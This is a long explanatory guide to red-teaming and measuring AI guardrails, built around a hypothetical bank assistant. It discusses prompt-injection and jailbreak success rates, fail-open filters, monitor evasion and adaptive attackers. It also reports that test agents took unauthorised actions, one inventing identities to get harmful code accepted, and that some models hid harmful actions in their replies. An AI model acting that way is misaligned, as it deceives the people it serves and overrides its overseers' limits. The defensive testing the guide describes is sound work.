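| Breach | The assistant reveals a balance, payment or address, or confirms that the victim has an account |

The bank should check the assumptions against its fraud records. If a third of last year's cases involved stolen identity details, assuming that the identity check works leaves those cases out of the test. The bank then needs another requirement for callers who pass the check dishonestly.

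The second step is a plan that lists the safeguards. UK AISI divides them into three kinds. Access safeguards, such as blocking a phone number after several failed identity checks, keep attackers away from the system. System safeguards limit what people can do once they have access, and include the output filter and any limit on which records the account tool returns. Maintenance safeguards keep the others effective. At the bank, a named employee might review blocked calls every week and update the filters, and the plan has a gap if the bank can't name that employee.

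Next, the bank gathers evidence that the safeguards work. It can have a red team attack them together or one at a time, run an existing set of attacks, or use a program that searches for new ones. UK AISI recommends that outsiders either collect some of this evidence or assess what the developer has collected.

The fourth step is to plan regular reassessments, because people keep finding new *jailbreaks*, inputs that get a model to ignore its restrictions. Finally, the developer has to decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and write down why. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gives an example in the form of a *safety case*, a structured argument that connects each claim about a system to the evidence for it.

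The developer judges its own evidence, which is a weakness. UK AISI therefore suggests that outside parties review and criticise the justification, and that developers publish it, redacted if necessary. The bank's internal auditors could do this review, provided they see the failed tests as well as the summary.

### What each group contributes

AI testers know how models behave. For instance, they know a model may refuse a request nine times and grant it the tenth, so they won't rule out an attack after one refusal. Security staff know what each tool has permission to do, what the logs record, where the software has known flaws, and how to respond to a break-in.

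Suppose the AI testers find that, in about one call in 20, they can get the assistant to request a stranger's record from the account tool, which does no harm if the tool refuses. Meanwhile, the security staff notice that the tool can read every customer's record, because an engineer gave it broad permissions during an early trial and never removed them. As long as the assistant requests only the caller's own record, those permissions are harmless too. If the two groups report separately, each may rate its problem as low priority, even though the two problems together let a caller read strangers' bank records.

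Subject experts judge how much harm a failure would do. Suppose the red team gets a bank's assistant to swear at a caller and, in another call, to confirm that a stranger has an account. Many engineers would report the swearing first, but a fraud investigator would worry more about the confirmation, because a thief would then know which bank to impersonate. For a similar reason, UK AISI included biosecurity specialists in its team for work with OpenAI, which wanted to know whether people could misuse its models to cause biological harm.

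Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, want an even broader team that includes people who understand policy and ethics. They also want a *blue team* of defenders to work with the red team throughout the system's life. Security staff call it *purple teaming* when the two teams work together to find weaknesses and improve the response.

### Rules of engagement

Before the exercise starts, the bank and the red team agree in writing on what the attackers may do. The bank's rules might look like this:

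- The team may attack a copy of the assistant, including its filters, tools and document store. It may not touch the live payment system or try to deceive employees who haven't agreed to take part.
- All customers are invented. If a test needs the live phone line, the team uses a few accounts that belong to the bank, with small balances and a label that the payments department can recognise.
- If testers see a real customer's data, they stop, report how they reached it, and don't copy it.
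- One named person can halt the exercise at any hour, and every tester has her phone number.
- The bank won't sue or discipline anyone who keeps to these rules in good faith.

Security researchers call the last rule a *safe harbour*, and Majumdar and colleagues want organisations to extend it to people who test AI systems. Without it, testers who find a serious problem have a reason not to report it.

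The bank also needs to talk to the developer of the model it rents. Developers watch for misuse, and several hundred attacks from one customer can look like misuse. OpenAI switched off its system for banning accounts while UK AISI was testing. Without a similar arrangement, the developer might suspend the bank's account during the exercise, and the live assistant could stop working too if it uses the same account.

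Written rules are not enough when the attacker is an AI agent. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) gives further details of the cyber tests in which UK AISI allowed internet access. Agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and 17 of the actions involved Claude Mythos 5. In one case, an agent invented identities to persuade the maintainer of a public software project to accept harmful code. A person rejected the code, and investigators found no real harm. The bank should therefore run an automated attacker only inside its isolated test environment.

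### Whether the defenders notice

An exercise can also test whether anyone at the bank would notice a real attack. For this, the bank might keep the first week secret from the analysts who watch for fraud and intrusions. Only the executive, the head of security and the person who can halt the exercise would know the dates.

Suppose the red team makes 60 attack calls that week, and the monitoring software raises an alert on 12 of them. Analysts open three of the alerts, dismiss two as noise, and recognise the other as an attack nine hours after the call. The software flagged 20% of the attack calls, but the bank recognised fewer than 2%. A better filter wouldn't help much, since the analysts ignored most of the alerts. Majumdar and colleagues warn about the same problem, which security staff call alert fatigue, where people stop checking alerts after enough false alarms.

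In the second week, the red team and the analysts go through the calls together and work out, for each one, which log should have recorded the attack and what the analyst would have had to do next. This is harder than with ordinary software because, if the assistant has paid the wrong refund, the analyst has to decide whether somebody manipulated it or it misread the policy. Majumdar and colleagues point out that response procedures written for conventional IT may not prepare staff to tell these apart. At the bank, the analyst may need to phone someone who knows the refund policy, so the exercise should check that this person answers.

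Detection can protect a system even when some attacks still work. OpenAI reports that, towards the end of UK AISI's testing in 2025, the testers could still find universal attacks, meaning jailbreaks that work for many different forbidden requests. But finding them took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. OpenAI concludes that its monitoring would probably catch a malicious user who tried the same thing, and eventually lead to a ban.

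This seems reasonable against an attacker who practises on one account, but it is weaker against one who spreads the practice over many accounts, or who develops the attack on another company's model and then tries it on OpenAI's. The bank's red team should therefore use several phone numbers and customer accounts to test whether the bank's analysts would connect the calls.

### When a filter fails or times out

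The bank's filters can break like any other software. If the output filter doesn't respond, the assistant can either speak the unchecked reply, which engineers call *failing open*, or hold it back, which they call *failing closed*. Suppose the filter times out in 0.5% of calls. At 100,000 calls a month, an assistant that fails open has no output filter in 500 of them, and the ordinary accuracy tests may never reveal this.

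Testers can cause these faults on purpose:

| Fault | What the testers do | Result that passes |
|---|---|---|
| The output filter doesn't answer | Switch it off in the middle of a call | The caller hears a fixed message, and an employee takes over |
| The output filter answers late | Delay its answer by ten seconds | The assistant waits or hands over the call, and no unchecked reply gets through |
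| The input filter returns an error | Make it send an error message in place of a verdict | The model never receives what the caller said |
| The output filter blocks a reply about a refund | Trigger the filter just after the assistant requests a payment | No money has moved, or the employee who takes over can see that it has |

The last fault is easy to overlook. If the assistant makes a payment before the filter checks its reply, blocking the reply hides the payment from the caller but doesn't stop it. A check on the assistant's actions has to run before the assistant acts.

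Attackers can also cause these failures. *Securing AI agents* (2026), by the consulting firm Milliman, describes a test of a travel assistant the firm built. One broad request led the assistant to make so many tool calls that an outside service reached its limit. If a caller can overload the bank's filter in a similar way, and the filter fails open, the caller can switch it off.

Failing closed has drawbacks too. If the input filter breaks, every caller has to wait for an employee, and someone will suggest turning the filter off temporarily. The bank should decide beforehand who may approve this. It might also keep a reduced service in which the assistant answers general questions but can't open accounts or make payments. Majumdar and colleagues recommend testing for this sort of *graceful degradation*, in which a system keeps some of its functions when part of it fails.

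### Grading, repair and retesting

The exercise may leave the bank with dozens of findings and too few engineers to fix them all at once. The bank can grade each finding by the harm it would cause and by who could cause that harm.

| Finding | Harm | Who could do it | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| The account tool returns any customer's record | Exposes every customer | Anyone who manipulates the assistant | Critical |
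| The assistant pays a refund that the policy forbids | Up to $100 per call | Any caller, in about one try in five | High |
| The assistant reads out part of its instructions | Helps later attackers a little | Any caller | Medium |
| The assistant swears | Embarrassment | Any caller who works at it | Low |

These grades depend on how the bank uses the system. The $100 limit keeps the loss from a forbidden refund small, but the same finding would be critical in an assistant that could approve mortgages. A model's developer often doesn't know how the model will be used. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and UK AISI therefore list how to judge severity among the unsolved questions about safeguard flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

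The best repairs usually work whatever the attacker says. An output filter that looks for other people's balances may miss some, but an account tool that can open only the caller's own record protects everyone else's even if an attacker takes full control of the assistant. Some findings call for larger changes. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that government testers found a universal jailbreak that evaded the company's detection methods. Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of attack instead of patching the one example.

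Retesting a repair takes more attempts than people tend to expect. Suppose the forbidden refund worked in one try in five before the repair. An unrepaired assistant would still resist ten attacks in a row 11% of the time ($0.8^{10}$), and testers need 14 failed attacks in a row to bring that chance below 5%. They should also try different versions of the attack, since the engineers may have fixed only the one in the report. Then they rerun the ordinary refund scenarios, because the repair may also make the assistant refuse honest callers.

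People outside the organisation will continue to report flaws after the exercise. Software companies have long invited such reports, sometimes for a reward known as a *bug bounty*, and OpenAI and Anthropic have extended the practice to their safeguards. NCSC and UK AISI broadly welcome these programmes, but warn that sorting the reports can take a lot of work and that a programme doesn't by itself make a model safer. They advise developers to define what counts as a finding, deal with known weaknesses before inviting reports, and make reports easy to track and reproduce.

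A modest version would probably be enough for the bank: a published address, a promise of safe harbour, and an employee who reads the reports. Some reports will concern the rented model or a bought filter, and the bank should pass these on to the supplier because other customers may have the same flaw. Majumdar and colleagues propose coordination centres that would send standardised reports to everyone affected.

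### What inside access adds

UK AISI's work with OpenAI shows how much access a developer can give its testers. From May 2025, the institute tested the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with certain guardrails removed, and the internal rules on what counted as misuse. UK AISI could also read the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, and OpenAI turned off some protections so that the testers could examine others separately.

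The two teams met about once a week until the release of GPT-5 in August. UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked again. The institute submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led to engineering changes, some to changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies, and others to more training for its *classifiers*, the models that sort permitted from forbidden content. Testing the complete product was especially useful because it revealed configuration faults that let harmful content enter or leave without triggering moderation. Testers would have missed these faults if they had studied only the model.

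Anthropic gave both governments' testers similar access. They could develop an attack on an unprotected model, then refine it against increasingly strong safeguards. They could also see the classifiers' scores for their attempts. The teams were in contact every day during critical phases.

Real attackers don't have this inside access. They don't know why an attempt failed, and the developer may ban them before they find out. A success with inside access therefore doesn't show that an outsider could do the same, and OpenAI says that some of UK AISI's findings would have been much harder for malicious users to reach. But inside access helps testers find more faults in the limited time before release, including some that an outsider may find if given a year.

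The bank could use two groups of testers. One gets a phone number and a customer account, like the fraudster in the threat model. The other also gets the assistant's instructions, the filter scores and the logs. If only the second group finds a fault, the bank knows that an attacker would need inside knowledge or a lot of patience. The fault still matters, because former employees have that knowledge.

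The public evidence about these collaborations comes mostly from the companies. The UK AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both developers gave the institute non-public tools and details of their safeguards. OpenAI reports the institute's view that the safeguards became substantially stronger. Neither company's account gives success rates for the same attacks before and after the repairs, so readers can't tell how much stronger the safeguards became.

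### Government access in late 2026

These arrangements are voluntary and became less certain in 2026. Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to Financial Times sources cited by Ticong. The White House also asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI before release. It has since dropped this request, according to a Telegraph report described in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Britain's AI minister says the institute will keep its early access (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026).

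In the United States, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 created a voluntary scheme for models with advanced cyber capabilities. Agencies identify these models with a classified benchmark and ask participating developers for up to 30 days of access before the models go to selected "trusted partners". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake.

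Little of this is public. The administration finalised its testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It later declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

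CAISI has also changed since May, when it was still signing agreements to test models before and after release and had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to Executive Gov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026). By November it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that this could lead the centre to soften its findings, while others think it might bring more influence and money.

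Testing by outsiders may increase. In September, six large AI companies signed a pledge that includes independent audits. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes this as part of a self-regulatory approach. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. It also describes three proposals in Congress that would let the government block dangerous models. One would put government evaluators inside the companies, and the other two would rely on independent organisations.

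For now, the bank can't count on seeing what a government found in the model the bank rents. It can ask the developer for the findings, perhaps under a confidentiality agreement. Even a full answer would cover only the developer's model and safeguards, not the bank's account tool.

### Testing more than the model

Most organisations that deploy an AI system will never work with a government institute, and Milliman's exercise is closer to what they can afford. The firm built a fictional assistant for booking holidays in Cornwall, with an input guardrail and written instructions to keep it on topic. DeepKeep, an Israeli security company, then attacked it with an automated agent, while its researchers handled the longer conversations by hand. DeepKeep had access only to the assistant's public connection and never saw its code.

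DeepKeep reported nine findings. The assistant revealed its database query, disclosed booking details of a supposed third party without checking who was asking, and confirmed a free night that nobody had authorised. It also inserted fake records and agreed to add a column to the hotel database. A security specialist would probably ask why a booking assistant had permission to change the database's structure. Removing that permission would have prevented the new column, no matter how persuasive the attacker was.

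Milliman concludes that the guardrail wasn't fit for real use and that agents need protection at several points. It also reports that DeepKeep's own firewall, tested only on user input, blocked 94% of attacks and 4% of legitimate requests. DeepKeep therefore both found the problem and sells the kind of product that solves it. Milliman doesn't say how many attacks and legitimate requests the test contained, or whether DeepKeep had seen the attacks before. The nine findings are more convincing than the firewall's score because each describes a specific failure that somebody could try to reproduce. They still come from a single demonstration assistant, so they don't show how often real products fail, although Milliman describes the assistant's design as common. A bank that hires a firm that both tests for problems and sells the solutions should have somebody else test any product the firm recommends.

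Majumdar and colleagues argue more broadly that AI red teams have narrowed their work to finding faults in models, and neglect the surrounding software, the people who use it and the decisions behind it. They want red teams to work at every stage of a system's life, from asking whether the problem needs AI to checking what happens to the data after the system is retired.

A break-in at the consulting firm McKinsey supports their point about software. According to Milliman, in February 2026 an AI agent got into the firm's internal AI platform in under two hours and extracted 46.5 million chat messages. The agent exploited a well-known kind of database flaw, behind 22 connection points that required no login. Testers who only typed requests into the chat window could have missed it for months. The two ChatGPT Agent flaws and the configuration faults that UK AISI found were also outside the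 model.

Testing the model separately is still useful because its developer can do it once for thousands of customers, and the bank can't retrain a rented model anyway. If red teaming in the broader programme includes questioning the business case and planning the system's retirement, it becomes hard to distinguish from general risk management, and the people who are good at breaking into systems may have less time to test them. Majumdar and colleagues offer a framework rather than measurements, and they concede that cybersecurity methods may not transfer well to systems whose behaviour varies from run to run.

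They seem right on the narrower point. The bank can check whether security staff were really involved by noting beside each finding which parts of the system the attack passed through. If every entry lists only the model, the staff probably weren't really involved.

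## Measuring how well guardrails hold

After the repairs, the executive will want to know how often an attack still works. The red team could truthfully answer 2%, 10% or 20% from the same results.

### Attempts, scenarios and repeated tries

Suppose the team wrote 40 attack scenarios and tried each one 50 times. Of the 2,000 attempts, 40 succeeded, so the *attack success rate* per attempt is 2%. All 40 successes came from four scenarios, ten from each. At least one attempt worked in four of the 40 scenarios, so the success rate per scenario is 10%. A fraudster who sticks to one of those four scenarios succeeds 20% of the time.

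The rate per attempt is the most useful figure for judging the risk from an attacker who gets one chance, such as somebody who posts a single doctored letter to the bank. The rate per scenario shows how many different ways there are to get past the guardrails, but it depends on how many attempts the team made and means little unless that number is reported with it. With 500 attempts at each scenario instead of 50, the team might have broken six scenarios rather than four with the same assistant.

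For an attacker who can keep calling, the bank needs the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If every attempt has the same chance $p$ and the attempts are independent, this is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

At a 2% success rate per attempt, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 26% of the time. But the average across these 40 scenarios is 9.6%. At least one of 15 attempts succeeds 96% of the time in the four weak scenarios and never in the other 36, assuming that 50 failures in a row mean a scenario is safe. The formula overestimates the success rate whenever scenarios differ in difficulty, because many of the extra attempts go to scenarios that the attacker has already broken or can't break.

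Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, shows the same effect in real results. In a test with 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios, a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time. For 15 attempts, the formula predicts $1 - 0.998^{15}$, or 3.0%, but the reported figure is 2.0%. Rounding can't explain this, because even a rate of 0.15% would give 2.2%. The gap is larger for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A single attempt succeeded 3.1% of the time, so the formula predicts 38% for 15 attempts, but the reported figure is 20.0%. The gaps probably arise because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others.

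In a separate coding test, an automated attacker had 200 attempts against Opus 5 in each of 40 scenarios, and 0.56% of all attempts succeeded. The attacker succeeded at least once in 13 scenarios, compared with the 27 or so expected if every attempt had had the same chance of success.

The formula can also give too low a result, because it assumes that the 15th attempt is no more likely to succeed than the first, when an attacker has usually learned something from the 14 refusals before it. The bank should therefore measure success after $k$ attempts directly, using attackers who can see the results of their earlier attempts. Any confidence interval should treat each scenario, not each attempt, as an independent case.

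### The public competition of 2026

The 28 scenarios came out of a series of public contests. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) describes an earlier contest, which the security-testing company Gray Swan ran over three weeks with a $40,000 prize pool. In that contest, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 attempts succeeded.

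Each scenario gave an AI agent an ordinary job, such as checking email, and let the attacker control one piece of content the agent would read. An attack usually succeeded only if the agent took a specific harmful action and its final reply showed no sign of it. In most scenarios, a program checked the action and an AI model graded the reply.

Participants could try an attack as often as they liked before submitting it for judging, and they submitted 67,634 of their attempts. Dziemian and colleagues report an overall success rate of 3.2%, which is the number of successes divided by all attempts. Dividing by submissions would give 12.8%. If a supplier tells the bank that only 1% of attacks work, the bank should ask what it counted as an attack.

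The share of attacks that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. General ability was a poor predictor of resistance to attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85% on a test of graduate-level science questions, but attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded 4.8% of the time, a little over half of Gemini's rate.

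These rates exclude attacks that succeeded but were revealed in the assistant's reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and in roughly half of those its reply did not reveal it. The bank loses the money whether or not the assistant mentions the payment, so it should count harmful actions first and concealment separately. Concealment still matters because it affects how soon anyone notices the payment.

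The attackers had unusual advantages. They could read the whole conversation before writing an attack, and they knew exactly which action they had to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues call the rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks. This seems too reassuring, because the rates average over hundreds of people of very different skill, and a few good attackers disproportionately influenced the results. One of them might well do better than average even with less information. Successes also kept coming at a roughly constant rate until the end, so the participants hadn't run out of ideas.

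After the competition, the researchers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. The 44 attacks in this set that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the others, but none of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5. One family of 63 nearly identical attacks covered 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests that such attacks may exploit weaknesses that many models share in how they follow instructions.

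A bank that tests its assistant with published attacks needs to know how they were selected. The researchers published 95 of their attacks, all of which had worked against Qwen3 VL and failed on every closed model (one whose developer keeps its internal parameters private). That was a responsible choice, but a bank that runs these attacks against an assistant built on a closed model should expect a success rate near zero and would learn almost nothing from it.

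Gray Swan has kept running competitions and adding the attacks to its benchmark. By September 2026, when Anthropic published its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the benchmark had grown to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Opus 5's attack success rate after 15 attempts rose from 2.0% in July to 4.8%. The new attacks may not fully explain the increase, because the September test also let some requests pass to an older model. Fable 5.1 had the lowest rate, at 1.0%. The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2%, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

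Models that were targets in a competition tend to do worse on the resulting benchmark, because people wrote some of the attacks specifically for them. Anthropic's September comparison therefore leaves those models out. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, described in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), dated 9 November, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November. The bank should therefore look up the results for the version it rents.

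### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A benchmark that replays old attacks uses a *fixed attack set*. It is easy to rerun and tests every system against the same attacks, so it works well for comparing two versions of the assistant. A low attack success rate shows that the system resists those attacks. It is much weaker evidence that the system would resist a person who studies it, because the developer has had time to learn from the attacks and the attackers have had no chance to respond.

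An *adaptive attack* changes in response to the target system's defences. Dziemian and colleagues cite research in which adaptive attacks easily got past defences with a reported attack success rate of 0%.

Fixed test sets also become less useful as models approach the maximum score. Anthropic dropped one benchmark in 2026 because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) retires two for the same reason. A block rate for one known technique covers even less. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier in Fable 5 blocks, in over 99% of cases, the jailbreak that had prompted US export controls. That is a good fix, but the figure doesn't show how well the classifier would block a new jailbreak.

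The September card shows how much can depend on the attacker. Gray Swan's automated attacker, called Shade, had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks, and ran it on the same scenarios. These are the success rates per attempt, with the number of broken scenarios in brackets:

| Model | Older attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
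|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7) | 19.5% (36) | 15.8% (35) |
| Opus 5 | 2.7% (27) | 90.9% (40) | 18.2% (40) |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.3% (31) | 56.9% (38) | 12.8% (36) |
| Fable 5 | 9.7% (31) | 86.9% (40) | 34.1% (39) |

The probes in the last column are an extra safeguard. They check tool outputs and flag anything that looks like a hidden instruction.

Opus 5 went from second best to worst. The 2.7% reflected the older attacker's limits at least as much as the model's resistance. With probes, the stronger attacker succeeded in only 18.2% of its attempts against Opus 5, but it still broke all 40 scenarios. Against an attacker with 200 tries, the probes mostly delayed success. The delay is useful mainly if the bank notices the failed attempts.

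A real attacker probably wouldn't reach 90.9%. Gray Swan trained the new version of Shade on the same scenarios it then attacked, and Anthropic describes that version as a stress test, not a forecast. Shade also isn't fully adaptive, because Gray Swan trained the older version against earlier Claude models and ran it unchanged against the new ones. An attacker who could practise on the finished product would have an advantage over Shade.

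A related problem arises when a developer trains and tests a model on similar attacks. OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker called GPT-Red and also uses GPT-Red evaluations to measure resistance to prompt injection. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the share of indirect attacks that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the share that succeeded fell from about 1 in 27 to 1 in 480. Some of this improvement may apply only to GPT-Red's attacks. OpenAI handles this problem better for jailbreaks. Half the prompts in its fixed sets come from an attacker that it kept out of training, and it also ran adaptive attackers that can probe the model over several turns. In those adaptive tests, the attacker gets $n$ attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of them.

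The bank's red team can run a simple adaptive test. For each scenario, it gets a fixed number of attempts, sees whether the filter or the model stopped each one, and revises the next attempt accordingly. The team should record which attempt first succeeded. If the first success usually came within a few attempts, the guardrails are weak against anybody. If it usually came after a hundred, slowing down or locking out repeat callers may help more than adding another filter.

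### Settings and added safeguards

Resistance in one kind of work says surprisingly little about another. The July card gives success rates per attempt in three settings. The figures before the arrows are for the model alone, and those after the arrows are with added safeguards:

| Setting | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 7.0% → 2.1% | 0.56% → 0.18% | 0.45% → 0.41% |
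| Using a computer's screen and mouse | 7.1% → 5.1% | 0.54% → 0.25% | 0.82% → 0.46% |
| Browsing the web | 31.5% → 0.08% | 3.7% → 0% | 29.7% → 0% |

Mythos 5 did slightly better than Opus 5 in the coding test but was eight times as easy to hijack in the browser. The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the attacks came from Shade in the first two settings and from professional red teamers in the browser. But rates also differed in the public competition, where the same crowd could attack in every setting, with 4.8% for agents using tools, 3.1% for agents operating a screen and 2.5% for coding agents. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) similarly reports that GPT-5.6 resisted attacks typed into the chat much better than attacks that arrived through tools and outside content. The bank's assistant uses tools and reads customers' letters,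 so a low rate for typed attacks isn't enough to show that its guardrails hold.

The browser tests add a second safeguard to the probes, a classifier that blocks dangerous actions as the model outputs them, so an attack has to get past both. In the September version of this test, with ten attempts at each of 110 scenarios, no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 with both safeguards on. This is encouraging, but the red teamers had developed their attacks on the older Opus 4.7, and nobody revised them to get around the two safeguards.

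Small changes in configuration can matter as much as the choice of model. Many recent models can write out their reasoning before they answer, which developers call thinking. Gray Swan found that some of its runs labelled "without thinking" had used it because a default setting had changed. In the screen-and-mouse test, the July card listed Opus 5's success rate without thinking as 0.39%, which was corrected to 3.57% in September. The bank should test with the exact settings it plans to release and save them with the results.

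A guardrail against one danger can weaken protection against another. Fable 5.1 has a classifier that flags possible hacking misuse and passes suspicious requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. In the coding test with the older attacker, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that got a valid response, and 9.8% of the attacks on those succeeded. None succeeded among the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The classifier had therefore made the product easier to hijack. The lack of successful attacks on Fable 5.1 doesn't prove that it is safe on its own, since the classifier determined which requests it answered. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the fallback made no noticeable difference.

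To find problems like this, the bank has to test the assistant with all its safeguards on and then with each one switched off in turn. Testing only the complete product can hide a missing layer, and a single failure in another layer could then leave no protection. SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks, had access to GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes requests for help in evading screening, which every version with full safeguards refused. But in an early version with the outer classifiers switched off, the model itself rarely refused. SecureBio reported this, and the updated version that OpenAI supplied refused every such request.

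### False blocks

Stricter filters would improve all of the bank's attack results, but they would also block more honest callers. Because attacks are rare, honest callers can make up a much larger share of those blocked than the filter's error rate suggests.

Suppose that one request in 10,000 is an attack, and that the input filter catches 95% of attacks and wrongly blocks 0.5% of permitted requests. A million requests then contain 100 attacks, and the filter stops 95 of them. It also stops about 5,000 of the 999,900 permitted requests. Of roughly 5,095 blocked requests, only 95 are attacks, or 1.9%. In general, if $a$ is the share of requests that are attacks, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-block rate, the share of blocked requests that are attacks is

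$$\frac{a\,d}{a\,d + (1-a)\,f}$$

The firewall in Milliman's exercise blocked 94% of attacks and 4% of legitimate requests. If one in 10,000 requests were an attack, about one in 430 blocked requests would be an attack.

Honest callers also make repeated requests, so their risk of a false block adds up. If a call contains ten requests and each has an independent 0.5% chance of being wrongly blocked, 4.9% of honest calls will have at least one false block. At 100,000 honest calls a month, that is nearly 5,000 calls. In practice, false blocks probably cluster, because a caller whose problem sounds suspicious once will sound suspicious again when she rephrases it. Fewer people would then be affected, but some of them might never get their request accepted.

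Developers don't always report how often safeguards block harmless requests in a form that the bank can use. Anthropic writes in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it tuned Fable 5's safeguards conservatively, that they sometimes catch harmless requests, and that they trigger in less than 5% of sessions. That figure covers harmful and harmless requests together, but the bank wants to know how many of those sessions were harmless.

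A filter usually gives each request a score, and the bank chooses the threshold above which it blocks. Lowering the threshold stops more attacks and more honest callers. For a million requests with 100 attacks among them, the choice might look like this:

| Threshold | Attacks stopped | Permitted requests blocked | Share of blocks that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very strict | 99 | 20,000 | 0.5% |
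| Strict | 95 | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| Moderate | 80 | 500 | 14% |
| Lenient | 50 | 50 | 50% |

The bank can calculate the cost of stopping each extra attack. Suppose each false block costs $15 in employee time. Moving from the lenient to the moderate threshold stops 30 more attacks and adds 450 false blocks, at a cost of $225 per extra attack stopped. Moving from moderate to strict costs $4,500 per extra attack stopped, and moving from strict to very strict costs $56,250. If a missed attack costs the bank $4,000 on average, the moderate threshold is narrowly the best of the four. This calculation works for stolen refunds but is less useful for leaked account details, because people at the bank won't be able to agree on what a leak costs.

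It also treats each attack as a single event. If a filter catches 80% of attempts, a fraudster who tries ten times has an 89% chance of getting past it at least once, and a 40% chance if it catches 95%. If the bank hands the call to an employee and locks the account after the third block, those chances fall to 49% and 14%. Even if he gets past the filter, the model or the refund limit may still stop him. Few honest callers will be falsely blocked three times in one call, but any who are because their problems sound suspicious will need a quick way to reach a person.

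To measure false blocks, the bank needs to test the filter on both ordinary requests and permitted requests that resemble attacks, such as a customer reporting that a thief has used her card. It should report the results for each separately, because the ordinary requests show how often honest callers get blocked, while the requests that resemble attacks help engineers find where the filter goes wrong.

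Anthropic's coding test pairs 61 malicious requests with 61 sensitive but permitted ones and runs each ten times. In July, Sonnet 5 refused more of the malicious requests than Opus 5 (92.4% against 89.0%) but completed fewer of the permitted ones (91.6% against 99.8%), so a bank choosing between them should look at both measures. By September, after changes to the test, Sonnet 5's score on permitted requests had risen to 96.9% and Opus 5's refusals of malicious ones had fallen to 83.6%, so the bank shouldn't compare figures from different system cards.

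Sixty-one permitted requests are far too few to measure a false-block rate of 0.5%. The easiest way to get more is to run the filter in shadow mode for a month and have people review a random sample of what it flags. Real attacks are so rare that nearly everything the filter flags will be a false block.

### People, programs and competitions

Skilled people cost the most per attempt. Two testers at $1,000 a day each would cost the bank $20,000 for two weeks, or $50 per attempt if they make 400 careful attempts. They are worth the cost because they notice problems that nobody told them to look for, such as the combination of flaws in ChatGPT Agent. They can also judge whether a strange result would matter to a real customer.

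An automated attacker can make 8,000 attempts, as many as Shade made against each model in the coding test. At 20 cents each, that would cost the bank $1,600, plus the work of setting up the attacker and checking its successes. The bank can repeat the run after every change, which it could never afford to do with human testers. But the attacker finds only the kinds of failure that its scoring program can detect, and the jump from 2.7% to 90.9% shows how misleading a weak scoring program can be. A clean result is stronger evidence that the guardrails hold if the same attacker has recently broken a comparable system.

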